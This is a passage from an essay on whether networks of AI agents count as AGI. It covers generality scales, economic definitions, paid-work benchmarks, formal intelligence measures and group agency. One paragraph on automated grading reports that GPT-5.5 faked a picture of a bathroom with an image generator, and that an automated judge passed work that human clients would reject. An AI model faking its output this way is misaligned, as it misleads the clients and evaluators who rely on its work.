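Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, fill in the missing steps with a scale from G.0 to G.5. A G.1 agent has mastered one task, such as a single game, and a G.2 agent has mastered a group of closely related tasks. G.3 requires success in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities, G.4 requires it in most human cognitive domains, and G.5 requires it in all of them. The twenty-specialist network would be at G.3, or at G.4 if its fields covered most human cognitive domains, and its failure at marine insurance would rule out only G.5.

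Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale avoids the all-or-nothing verdict. Lassiter and Bent point out that it measures how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are, whereas the levels of Morris and colleagues depend on minimum performance. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set no percentile for mastery, so their scale can't distinguish a network of experts from a network of passable amateurs.

Their framework is about agents, but it could also cover networks, because one of the definitions they build on allows an agent architecture to consist of several agents working together. They also expect an agent's profile to change with the tools and software around the model. In their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets higher grades than ChatGPT-3.5 without them for autonomy, impact on its environment and complexity of goals, but both get G.3 for generality. Since the models differ as well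 as the tools, the comparison doesn't isolate the tools' effect.

The scale sets a rather low bar for networks in one respect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that a G.1 agent can't transfer its skill even to closely related domains, but they describe G.3 and above only by the domains an agent covers. A network with enough G.1 agents and a good dispatcher could therefore reach G.3 without transferring any skill between tasks.

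### People or organisations at the top

Morris and colleagues require a Level 5 system to outperform every human, apparently one at a time. This is a strange standard for a network. An aircraft manufacturer designs airliners better than any person working alone, but nobody considers its staff a superintelligence. A network of agents could likewise outperform every individual at most tasks by dividing up the work, yet still do worse than a well-run company.

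The highest level of OpenAI's own AGI scale is AI that can do the work of an organisation. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company had shared five levels with its staff: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. OpenAI's leaders placed their systems at the first level and close to the second. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, reasoners would solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and agents would act for a user over several days.

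Partway up, the scale switches from comparing systems with a person to comparing them with an organisation. The reported wording doesn't require a single model at the top level, and a company of agents would be an obvious way to reach it. But an organisation's work can be narrow. A network that ran a taxi firm would be doing the work of an organisation, even if it never invented anything and could do nothing else. The last level is therefore a better test of coordination than of generality.

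Genewein and colleagues describe their standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) as similar to Level 5, but with large groups of experts in place of individuals. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. An ASI should reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in theory build an ASI and let it do the work.

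Genewein and colleagues also consider collectives of AGIs as one of four routes to ASI. The AGIs might trade in a market or form something like an automated corporation. They could exchange information much faster than people can, so an AGI chief executive might talk to every employee directly and need few layers of management. Division of labour among these AGIs is supposed to produce ASI, whereas in Tomašev and colleagues' account it is supposed to produce AGI from agents that are not themselves AGIs.

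A network might not go through these stages in order. Joining specialists together gives expert performance across many fields, which a median person doesn't have. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. If the twenty-specialist network grew to cover most fields, it could be an Expert AGI on the grid and already past AGI in their terms, without ever having been about as capable as one human.

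But few real networks consist of such specialists. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since the agents may all be one general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. An examiner could check this by giving all twenty tests to a single copy of the model and changing only its instructions. If that copy passed them all, the other nineteen agents would have made the network faster but no more general.

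## Economic definitions applied to a network

An economic-substitution definition is based on how much paid work machines can do, rather than on mental abilities or percentiles. The best-known one is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, replaces "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems" but keeps the plural. Neither version makes clear whether the systems must cover most work together or each must do so alone.

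### Sixty jobs or six

People use plurals collectively and distributively. "The removal men carried a piano downstairs" means they carried it together, which is the collective reading. "The removal men wore gloves" means each wore his own pair, which is the distributive reading.

Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of job, all equally valuable, and ten AI systems each outperform humans at six of them, with no overlap. On the collective reading, the systems outperform humans at 60 kinds of job, which is a majority, so AGI has arrived. On the distributive reading, each system covers only six, so none is close to a majority.

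The distributive reading is more natural for a definition. If someone defines polyglots as people who speak most European languages, a roomful of people who speak one language each doesn't qualify, even if together they speak most of them. The word "general" also suggests that each system should be broad.

But the collective reading suits OpenAI's purpose better. The Charter is meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and AI's effect on jobs and incomes depends largely on how much work machines do in total. Workers in the sixty kinds of job would face much the same upheaval whether one system or ten outperformed them.

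The collective reading doesn't require a network. Ten companies that have never dealt with one another could sell the ten systems, and employers would buy whichever one they needed, making the choice the dispatcher would otherwise make. Patchwork AGI, as Tomašev and colleagues describe it, does require the agents to pass tasks among themselves.

Connections become necessary when the systems split up individual jobs. Suppose each of the 100 jobs consists of ten tasks, and each of ten systems can do a different one of those tasks in every job. No system can do a whole job. Together they can do all 100, but only if something passes the unfinished work along and checks that the pieces fit. Ten unconnected products would score zero on either reading, unless the buyer connected them.

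### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the requirement as "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so the test covers manual work that most capability checklists leave out.

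"AI programs" is also plural, and the ten systems would score either 60% together or 6% each. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, ranks the employment test as more demanding than the "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. That ranking seems to depend on one machine doing all the jobs. A university awards a degree to one student, so the college test applies to a single machine. A thousand programs that each did one job could pass the employment test even if none could complete the first year of a degree.

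Nilsson argued for building "habile" systems rather than a special-purpose program for each job. Habile systems are general-purpose machines that start with a limited set of abilities and can be taught any job, much as an employer trains a new recruit. This is good advice for engineers, but it is not part of the test, which measures how many jobs machines can do. A collection of specialized programs could still pass it.

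Nilsson's preference matters more once the list of jobs changes. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of people who once did arithmetic for a living. Electronic calculators took over their work but couldn't do the new jobs they retrained for. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI that automated all of today's remote work "without overfitting" could also take on new jobs, because it would probably have many of people's general skills. Specialists that are each built for one existing job are extremely overfitted. If the ten systems stayed the same while twenty new kinds of job appeared, they would cover 60 out of 120, which is no longer most. A network that could train new specialists would avoid this problem.

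### Autonomy with human help

The Charter also requires the systems to be "highly autonomous". A network of agents might run a firm of building surveyors, answering enquiries, doing the calculations and writing the reports. A licensed engineer signs each report, another person meets anxious clients, and a third climbs onto the roof with a camera.

The engineer's signature on the network's reports might be a formality. A trainee may also need a licensed colleague to sign, and we don't conclude that the trainee can't do the work. But if the engineer checks the calculations and often corrects them, the network is relying on skilled human labour. An examiner could find out which is the case by giving the engineer a batch of the network's reports and counting how many need changes before they are safe to sign.

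Trust is harder to separate from the work. Some clients are partly paying for reassurance from a person, which the network can't provide. This doesn't make the network less autonomous, but it reduces the amount of work at which it can outperform people. Climbing onto the roof also remains human work, even if agents are in charge of the survey and decide what to photograph, just as an architect is in charge of a design but depends on builders. If the economy has enough jobs like these, a network that only manages people might never outperform them at "most" work.

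In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects people to go on setting direction, making trade-offs and taking responsibility. The Charter's wording allows for people setting the direction, since human employees also work towards goals that someone else has chosen. It is harder to reconcile with people making the trade-offs, because that is a large part of what managers and professionals are paid for.

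Autonomy also depends on whether the unit is a single model or the whole network. A specialist that acts only when a dispatcher calls it isn't very autonomous, even if the network runs for weeks without human help. On the distributive reading, it could fail the Charter's definition on autonomy alone, regardless of how many jobs it can do. Conversely, if a person does the dispatching, each agent may be highly autonomous once it has a task, while the network can't start anything by itself.

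### Profit and Replacement AI

Another economic criterion is profit. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The definition mattered because the companies' contract made the arrival of AGI commercially important. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that narrow products can also earn billions, as the iPhone does without being generally intelligent.

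The reply is even more persuasive against a collection of products. Ten narrow AI products earning $10 billion each would meet the criterion, because profits add up whether or not the products are related. The criterion could also fail to recognise a real AGI, because profit depends on a company's costs and competitors as well as on what its machines can do. If three companies had equally capable systems and kept undercutting one another, all three might make very little money.

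Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", an economy-level concept. They define Replacement AI as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete.

This is a much higher standard than the Charter's, and the ten systems with their sixty jobs would fail it. It also makes cost part of the definition. If a specialist model can do a job for $50 that a person does for $200, but finding the right specialist and checking its work costs another $160, the network is more expensive than the person. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "an AI", but the consequence they describe doesn't depend on whether one AI or many do the work, since a worker is just as obsolete if a thousand specialists have taken it over.

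### Work that AI has already taken over

"Outperform" describes an ability. A system may be able to do a job even if the law forbids using it or employers haven't worked out how to. Employers can also cut jobs in the hope that AI will do the work, then find that it can't.

Some evidence suggests that AI is replacing human work. Siddiq and Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Clients' choices also became easier to predict from freelancers' hourly rates and harder to predict from their education, job history and ratings. Some of the demand may have moved to AI-related projects, which had larger budgets and involved more hours,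 according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. But a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

Figures like these measure the combined effect of many AI systems. Clients who stopped hiring illustrators, for example, may have used a dozen different image generators. Anyone who waits for AI to replace most human work before declaring AGI is therefore applying the definition to AI systems collectively, perhaps without meaning to.

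### Tests built from paid work

To measure ability directly, researchers give AI agents work that someone has paid for, or work modelled on it. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the agent's automation rate.

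When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects made up only 1.2% of the total value, so the result depends on whether "most work" means most projects or most of the money. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026.

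The rate is reported for one agent at a time, but that "agent" already combines several agents or models. In the July tests, a worker agent did the project, and a separate critic agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. Some earlier agents also called on other companies' models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that one setup generated videos with Google's Veo 3, so the model under test inherited Veo's weaknesses, such as garbled text.

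OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. As Epoch AI explains, an expert in the field compares the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 set a new record in April.

GDPval isn't a fair sample of economically valuable work, because its tasks are digital, come with clear instructions and need no contact with clients or colleagues. If it were, a single product would already have met the Charter's standard, even on the distributive reading. Brand and Burnham expect that an AI with a very high GDPval score would change jobs more than it replaced them, with people spending more time on planning, delegating and checking. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work, projects that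 involve dealing with the client, and work that requires a team, so an agent could score 100% and still be worse than people at much remote work.

Newer tests also score agents separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks in 55 fields, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes an "ultra" setting that runs four agents in parallel, but the company reported its scores on coding, browsing and security tests, not on Agents' Last Exam. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models only against one another, so its top rating, 1866 for Claude Opus 5.5, doesn't show whether the model beats people.

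### The best agent and all the agents

The collective reading requires a different number, the share of projects that at least one agent can complete. The Center for AI Safety's July results don't include this share, but they limit what it could be.

| July 2026 | Projects completed, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
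| All three, if the weaker two add nothing new | 38 | 15.8% |
| All three, if no two complete the same project | 73 | 30.4% |

If each agent's success on a project were independent of the others', the three together would complete about 28% of projects. The real figure is probably lower, because some projects are easier for all of them. In the 2025 tests, successes were concentrated in audio, images, writing and data collection.

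The choice of unit changes the score by up to a factor of two here, but it doesn't change the verdict, because even 30.4% is well short of most projects. Adding the five older agents on the Center for AI Safety's chart would bring the total to only 43%, even assuming that no two agents ever completed the same project. The laboratories have released stronger models since July, and if the best single score reached 30% or 40%, the verdict would depend on the choice of unit.

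Mazeika and colleagues do have one collective measure, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole bundle of projects if the client always uses the cheapest method that works:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(H_i,\ \min_j A_{ij})}{\sum_i H_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is what the professional charged for project $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is what agent $j$ costs for that project, or infinity if the agent fails. Suppose there are three projects at $100 each. Agent A can do the first for $10, agent B can do the second for $20, and neither can do the third. A alone would reduce the total bill by 30% and B alone by 27%. Together they would reduce it by 57%, from $300 to $130.

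This assumes a perfect dispatcher, because the client pays only for attempts that succeed. A client who didn't know which agent suited which project might have to try both agents on all three. At the same prices, those attempts would cost $90 and the professional who does the third project would cost another $100, reducing the saving to 37%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found that it led on automating business workflows and reasoning about professional documents, but did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA. Sol still produced the best-presented work on long office projects. A business might therefore do better with both models than with either one, if it knew which to use for each task.

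Checking the results is harder. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it gave earlier agents roughly the right pass rate. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, although people had accepted only 6.3%, so a client would have rejected at least 65% of the work it approved. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and spotting this required opening the 3D model. The judge ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so a dispatcher could use it to learn which agent is best on average, but couldn't rely on it to choose which of three floor plans to send to the client.

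## Formal measures of intelligence applied to groups

Checklists, percentiles and paid projects depend on someone's choice of tasks. A few researchers have tried to avoid that choice by defining intelligence mathematically, for any agent and any task. Their formulas describe a single agent, but an examiner can treat a group as that agent.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they imagined an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's score is

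$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most of the score. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

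The formula does not restrict what is inside the agent, π. Legg and Hutter's examples include a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. A committee that confers and then sends one reply has some probability of giving each possible reply, so it is an agent and has a score. A group needs only one input channel and one output channel. GPT-5 had both at its launch, since users typed into one box and got one answer. An open market of agents has neither until someone builds a single interface for it.

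Legg and Hutter defended this indifference to internal structure against two objections. Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answered that if such a machine really could cope with a huge range of problems, they wouldn't care how it did so. John Searle described a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Their reply was that the performance of the whole system is what matters.

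They thought ordinary IQ tests were unsuitable for machines because a computer might contain a collection of specialized algorithms, one for number sequences, another for shapes and another for analogies, and be almost useless at anything else. They proposed testing agents in every computable environment instead, and they did not exclude such collections.

The weights make it hard for a collection of models to score highly by adding specialists. Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward, because chess is a fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Suppose each of a billion specialist tasks takes 100 bits to describe. A network with a perfect specialist for every task would gain at most about 2⁻⁷⁰ from all of them combined, while a single 10-bit environment could add up to 2⁻¹⁰, or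 about a thousandth. To score well, a network needs some part that can learn simple patterns of any kind.

### Two specialists in three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A gets a perfect score in the simplest one and scores zero in the other two, while agent B does the reverse.

| Environment | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Reward with perfect dispatcher |
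|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **0.375** | **0.875** |

A scores higher than B even though B has mastered more environments. This ranking depends on the weights, which are controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for them. If the weights were reversed, A would score 0.125 and B 0.75, but the network would still score 0.875. The choice of weights can therefore reverse the ranking of the specialists without removing the advantage of connecting them.

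The score of 0.875 is for a network whose dispatcher is told which environment it is in. The formula gives an agent no such information, so the dispatcher has to infer it from the observations and rewards. This may be easy, for example if the first observation is a chessboard. But if the three environments look alike at first, the dispatcher has to experiment. Suppose each environment gives its reward in ten equal parts, one per turn, and the dispatcher runs A first and switches to B if no reward arrives. It loses a tenth of the reward in environments 2 and 3, and the network scores about 0.84. If a wrong first move ends the game, the network scores 0.5, the same as A alone.

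Even an ideal agent has to work out what kind of environment it is in. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It keeps track of every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A good dispatcher would approximate this. A high score depends largely on identifying the environment, so if a network of narrow specialists scored highly in environments that looked alike, most of its general intelligence would be in the dispatcher.

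Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

### The boundary between agent and environment

A, B and the network are three different agents, and the formula gives each its own score but does not determine which of them is "the AI". If A can send questions to B, an examiner could treat the pair as one agent. The examiner could equally treat B as part of A's environment without changing the messages that pass between them. Questions to B would then be among A's actions, and B's answers would be among A's observations.

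Legg and Hutter considered whether rewards belong inside the agent, since the pain of touching a hot stove arises inside the person. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum. They suggested that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which they then made part of the environment for simplicity. Their measure of intelligence can be applied only after someone has drawn the boundary between agent and environment, so it can't be used to decide whether a network is one agent or several.

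### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills:

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

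The average is over the tasks *T* in a chosen range. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on solving it. *C* is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p* is the probability that training follows that course.

The fraction compares three quantities with the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The system's priors, *P*, are the share of that program the system already contains before training. Its experience, *E*, is the relevant new information it receives during training. The generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

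Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with 200 bits of it and gets another 300 from training, and the remaining 500 go beyond what the training examples required. If the learner is certain to succeed and both ω and θ are 1, it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A specialist built for this task already contains the whole solution, so nothing is missing and it scores 0 / 1 = 0. On any other task, a fixed specialist never reaches the required level, so it scores zero too. Twenty such specialists also score zero, even with a perfect dispatcher, unless the dispatcher can learn to combine them for tasks that none of them was built for.

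This is almost the opposite of the result for A and B under universal intelligence when the dispatcher can recognise each environment at once. Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces, and considers the programs no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. In these terms the specialists are skill programs, and a network is intelligent only if it can produce new ones. Drexler's services that develop other services would qualify.

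A network that recruits specialists instead of training them is harder to score, because Chollet's formula has no step for recruitment. The same purchase can produce different scores, depending on whether the market that sold the specialist counts as part of the network. Suppose the learner above buys a finished specialist after the task arrives. If the purchase counts as information received during training, it supplies all 800 missing bits, and the score falls from 1 to 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. But if the market counts as part of the network from the start, the solution was there before training and the score is zero.

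The designer's choice of parts also counts as prior knowledge, as do the routing rules. Chollet describes an engineer who studies an IQ puzzle and writes a program to solve it, where the only intelligence shown is the engineer's. A developer who knows that a test covers contract law and organic chemistry, and installs a specialist in each, has done much the same. Parts that don't help with a task barely lower the system's measured intelligence, apart from the overhead of finding the relevant knowledge among them, so a network isn't penalised for size alone.

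Chollet accepts that measuring a system's priors in full is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The ARC puzzles, introduced in the same paper, therefore assume only basic notions such as objects and counting. Chollet has no objection in principle to calling groups intelligent. Markets, companies and science as an institution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and Chollet thinks the only reason people don't call them intelligent is that they aren't human-like enough.

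### Ten agents on a grid

Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016), in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, tested groups of simple software agents with a practical measure related to universal intelligence. The agents moved around a grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, travelled in repeating patterns. Each agent could see only its own cell and the neighbouring ones. It earned one point for sharing a cell with Good and up to half a point for being next to it, and lost points in the same way for Evil. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 episodes of 50 moves, and the score was the average number of points per move.

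The "local search" agents moved to the best cell they could see, or at random if all were equally good. Chmait and colleagues tested them alone and in groups of ten that cooperated in different ways. The grid sizes below are worked out from the paper's measure of uncertainty, which is based on the number of places the two objects could be.

| Local search agents | About 10 × 10 cells | About 20 × 20 cells | About 30 × 30 cells |
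|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.337 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| Ten leaving signals for one another | 0.403 | 0.143 | 0.058 |
| Ten following whichever found the highest reward | 0.374 | 0.214 | 0.144 |
| Ten imitating an expert | 0.573 | 0.167 | 0.073 |
| Ten pooling what they see | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.211 |

Cooperation helped in every case, but the best method depended on the grid. Pooling observations raised the score by 14% on the smallest grid and made it five times as high on the largest. Imitating the expert, which knew where Good would go next, worked best on the smallest grid. The others could follow the expert only when they could see it, which presumably happened less often on larger grids. A network may likewise get little from an excellent specialist if its other members can't find it.

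The groups' advantage came largely from searching. When Chmait and colleagues started every agent next to Good, local search agents did equally well alone and in groups. Agents that had learned by trial and error and shared what they learned still did better than those that had learned alone.

A group's score in these experiments is the mean of its members' scores. The mean can show that members did better on average in a group than alone, but not how the group would score as a single agent, although Chmait and colleagues describe the result as a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. The difference matters most for hierarchies, in which each agent received information from those below it. The top agent scored far higher than the group's average, because about half the agents were at the bottom and worked without help. An examiner who wanted one good answer from the group would look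 at the top agent's score, and might rate hierarchies much higher than the published averages suggest.

The agents were very simple, and Chmait and colleagues don't assume that their test measures general intelligence. The numbers are better evidence about how the scoring rule affects the result than about modern AI systems.

### A general factor in human groups

Intelligence tests for people can be short because human abilities are correlated. A single factor, known as *g*, accounts for much of the variation between people's scores. The correlation is even stronger among AI models tested one at a time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the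 variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, perhaps partly because the benchmarks all measure much the same thing.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. The factor behind this, which they called *c*, was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its cleverest member.

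Credé and Howardson disputed this in 2017 after reanalysing the published data and finding little support for a single general factor. In 2021 Riedl, Woolley and three colleagues defended the factor with a meta-analysis, and reported that how a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' individual skill did. The latest analysis, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), covers 1,356 groups from 22 studies and supports a hierarchy with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Riedl and Woolley worked on both of the later papers, so neither paper is independent confirmation of the original finding.

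Tests designed for individuals use a sample of questions to stand for many others, which works if abilities are correlated. Even if *c* is real, the evidence for it comes from groups in which the same few people, each generally intelligent, worked on every task. In a network of specialists, a different member may handle each task, so an examiner can infer almost nothing about the network's ability in chemistry from an excellent result in contract law. The examiner would have to test every field separately or show that networks of this kind have a general factor. Showing that would require results from many networks, since a factor describes how the members of a population differ.

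Stronger members do not always make a stronger group. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared teams built on eight language models in 25 simulated wildfire tasks. The choice of model significantly affected performance, but teams built on medium-sized models did better than those built on large ones.

### Groups of AI agents

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard than Chmait and colleagues. It counts a group as collectively intelligent only if the group, without a predefined hierarchy or protocol, does better than its best member could alone. A network with a built-in dispatcher therefore wouldn't qualify, however well it performed.

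Li and colleagues tested MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. They planted agents that looked like ordinary users and posted tasks with known answers, including very hard exam questions, problems whose clues were spread over several contributions, and simple counting games. On the hard questions, the network's agents as a group did worse than individual frontier models. Most posts of the other two kinds got no reply, although agents that did reply to the scattered clues often combined them correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents interact too little for their numbers to matter. This is good evidence that a large number of agents does not automatically become a capable group, but much weaker evidence about networks whose members have to pass work to one another.

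In research on human teams, a team shows weak synergy if it outperforms its average member and strong synergy if it matches or outperforms its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that human teams reliably perform at the expert's level when they know who the expert is, but otherwise usually achieve only weak synergy. It reports less favorable results for teams of language models.

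The fair standard also depends on the task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies a classification from the psychologist Ivan Steiner to teams of language models. In a disjunctive task, such as a riddle, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the others accept it. In a compensatory task, such as guessing the weight of an ox, the group averages its members' judgements so that their errors cancel out. Sending each task to one specialist suits riddles but loses the benefit of averaging in compensatory tasks.

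A group may also score higher only because it uses more computing power. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) therefore gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budgets across 260 configurations. Anyone comparing a network with one model or one person has to decide whether to impose a similar limit.

None of these scores shows whether the agents form a unit. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish an integrated collective from a collection of separate agents, using behavioural data alone. Roughly, it checks whether the agents' joint behaviour carries information about what happens next that their separate behaviour does not. This comes closer than a performance score to measuring whether a group is a unit. But integration comes in degrees, and a tightly integrated group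 could still perform badly on every task. The result could also depend on which agents the examiner chooses to include in the data.

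## Is "is it one AGI?" a question with an answer?

"Is it one AGI?" combines two questions: whether general capability is present, and how many things have it. People often answer only one of these about human organisations. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a preliminary survey, found that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence at mental tasks. A hospital can diagnose illnesses, run a payroll and plan a new wing, though no single employee could do all three. That doesn't settle whether the hospital is itself an agent or only a group of agents.

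### Counting needs a concept

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege imagined handing someone a pile of playing cards and asking for the number of "these". The person can't answer without knowing whether to count cards or packs, since 104 cards are also two packs. Similarly, a company might run one product that uses two models, with 5,000 copies of those models active and 40,000 conversations open. The question "How many AIs is that?" has at least four correct answers, depending on whether we count products, models, copies or conversations.

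Frege also noticed that some concepts can't be used to count things. Nobody can say how many red things a red cloth contains, because any piece of it is red too. "Generally capable" has much the same problem. If ten agents are each generally capable, then so is any team of them that works together reasonably well, and there are 1,023 possible teams, counting single agents as teams of one.

One solution is to count only groups that would fail without any one of their members. Ten specialist models, each covering a different one of the ten required fields, would then count as one AGI. But if the owner bought a second specialist in each field, there would be 1,024 ways to pick one per field, though at most two of these groups could be formed at once without sharing a model. It would be odd if buying ten spares turned one AGI into more than a thousand, so a sensible count also needs some account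 of what makes a group of models one system.

### Goals and decision procedures

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether companies and nation states can be single agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea of group agents in a 2011 book, and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extended it to AI. For List, an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Neurons, circuits or company rules can all provide these representations, so List treats a company as a kind of artificial intelligence implemented by people.

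List thinks group agents are real because social science needs them for its explanations. Economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit, and scholars of international relations model states as players in a game. If we can't explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. The argument doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as an agent explains nothing, or to workers on strike, who act together but each decide for themselves.

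A group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether to release a software update, which they should do only if it works, is secure and meets a real need. Each agent doubts a different condition. They vote on each condition separately, each passes by two to one, and the team releases an update that no member thinks it should release. List and Pettit proved more general results showing that a group can't always be rational if its view on each issue depends only on its members' views on that issue.

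*Groups as fictional agents* objects that we shouldn't attribute more mind to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. The three votes and the voting rule fully explain the release, and an engineer could read them in a log. But the same principle also counts against attributing minds to the individual agents, since in theory the arithmetic inside a model could explain each vote. In practice, people use whichever level of explanation they can manage, and for a team of a thousand agents that will often be the team as a whole.

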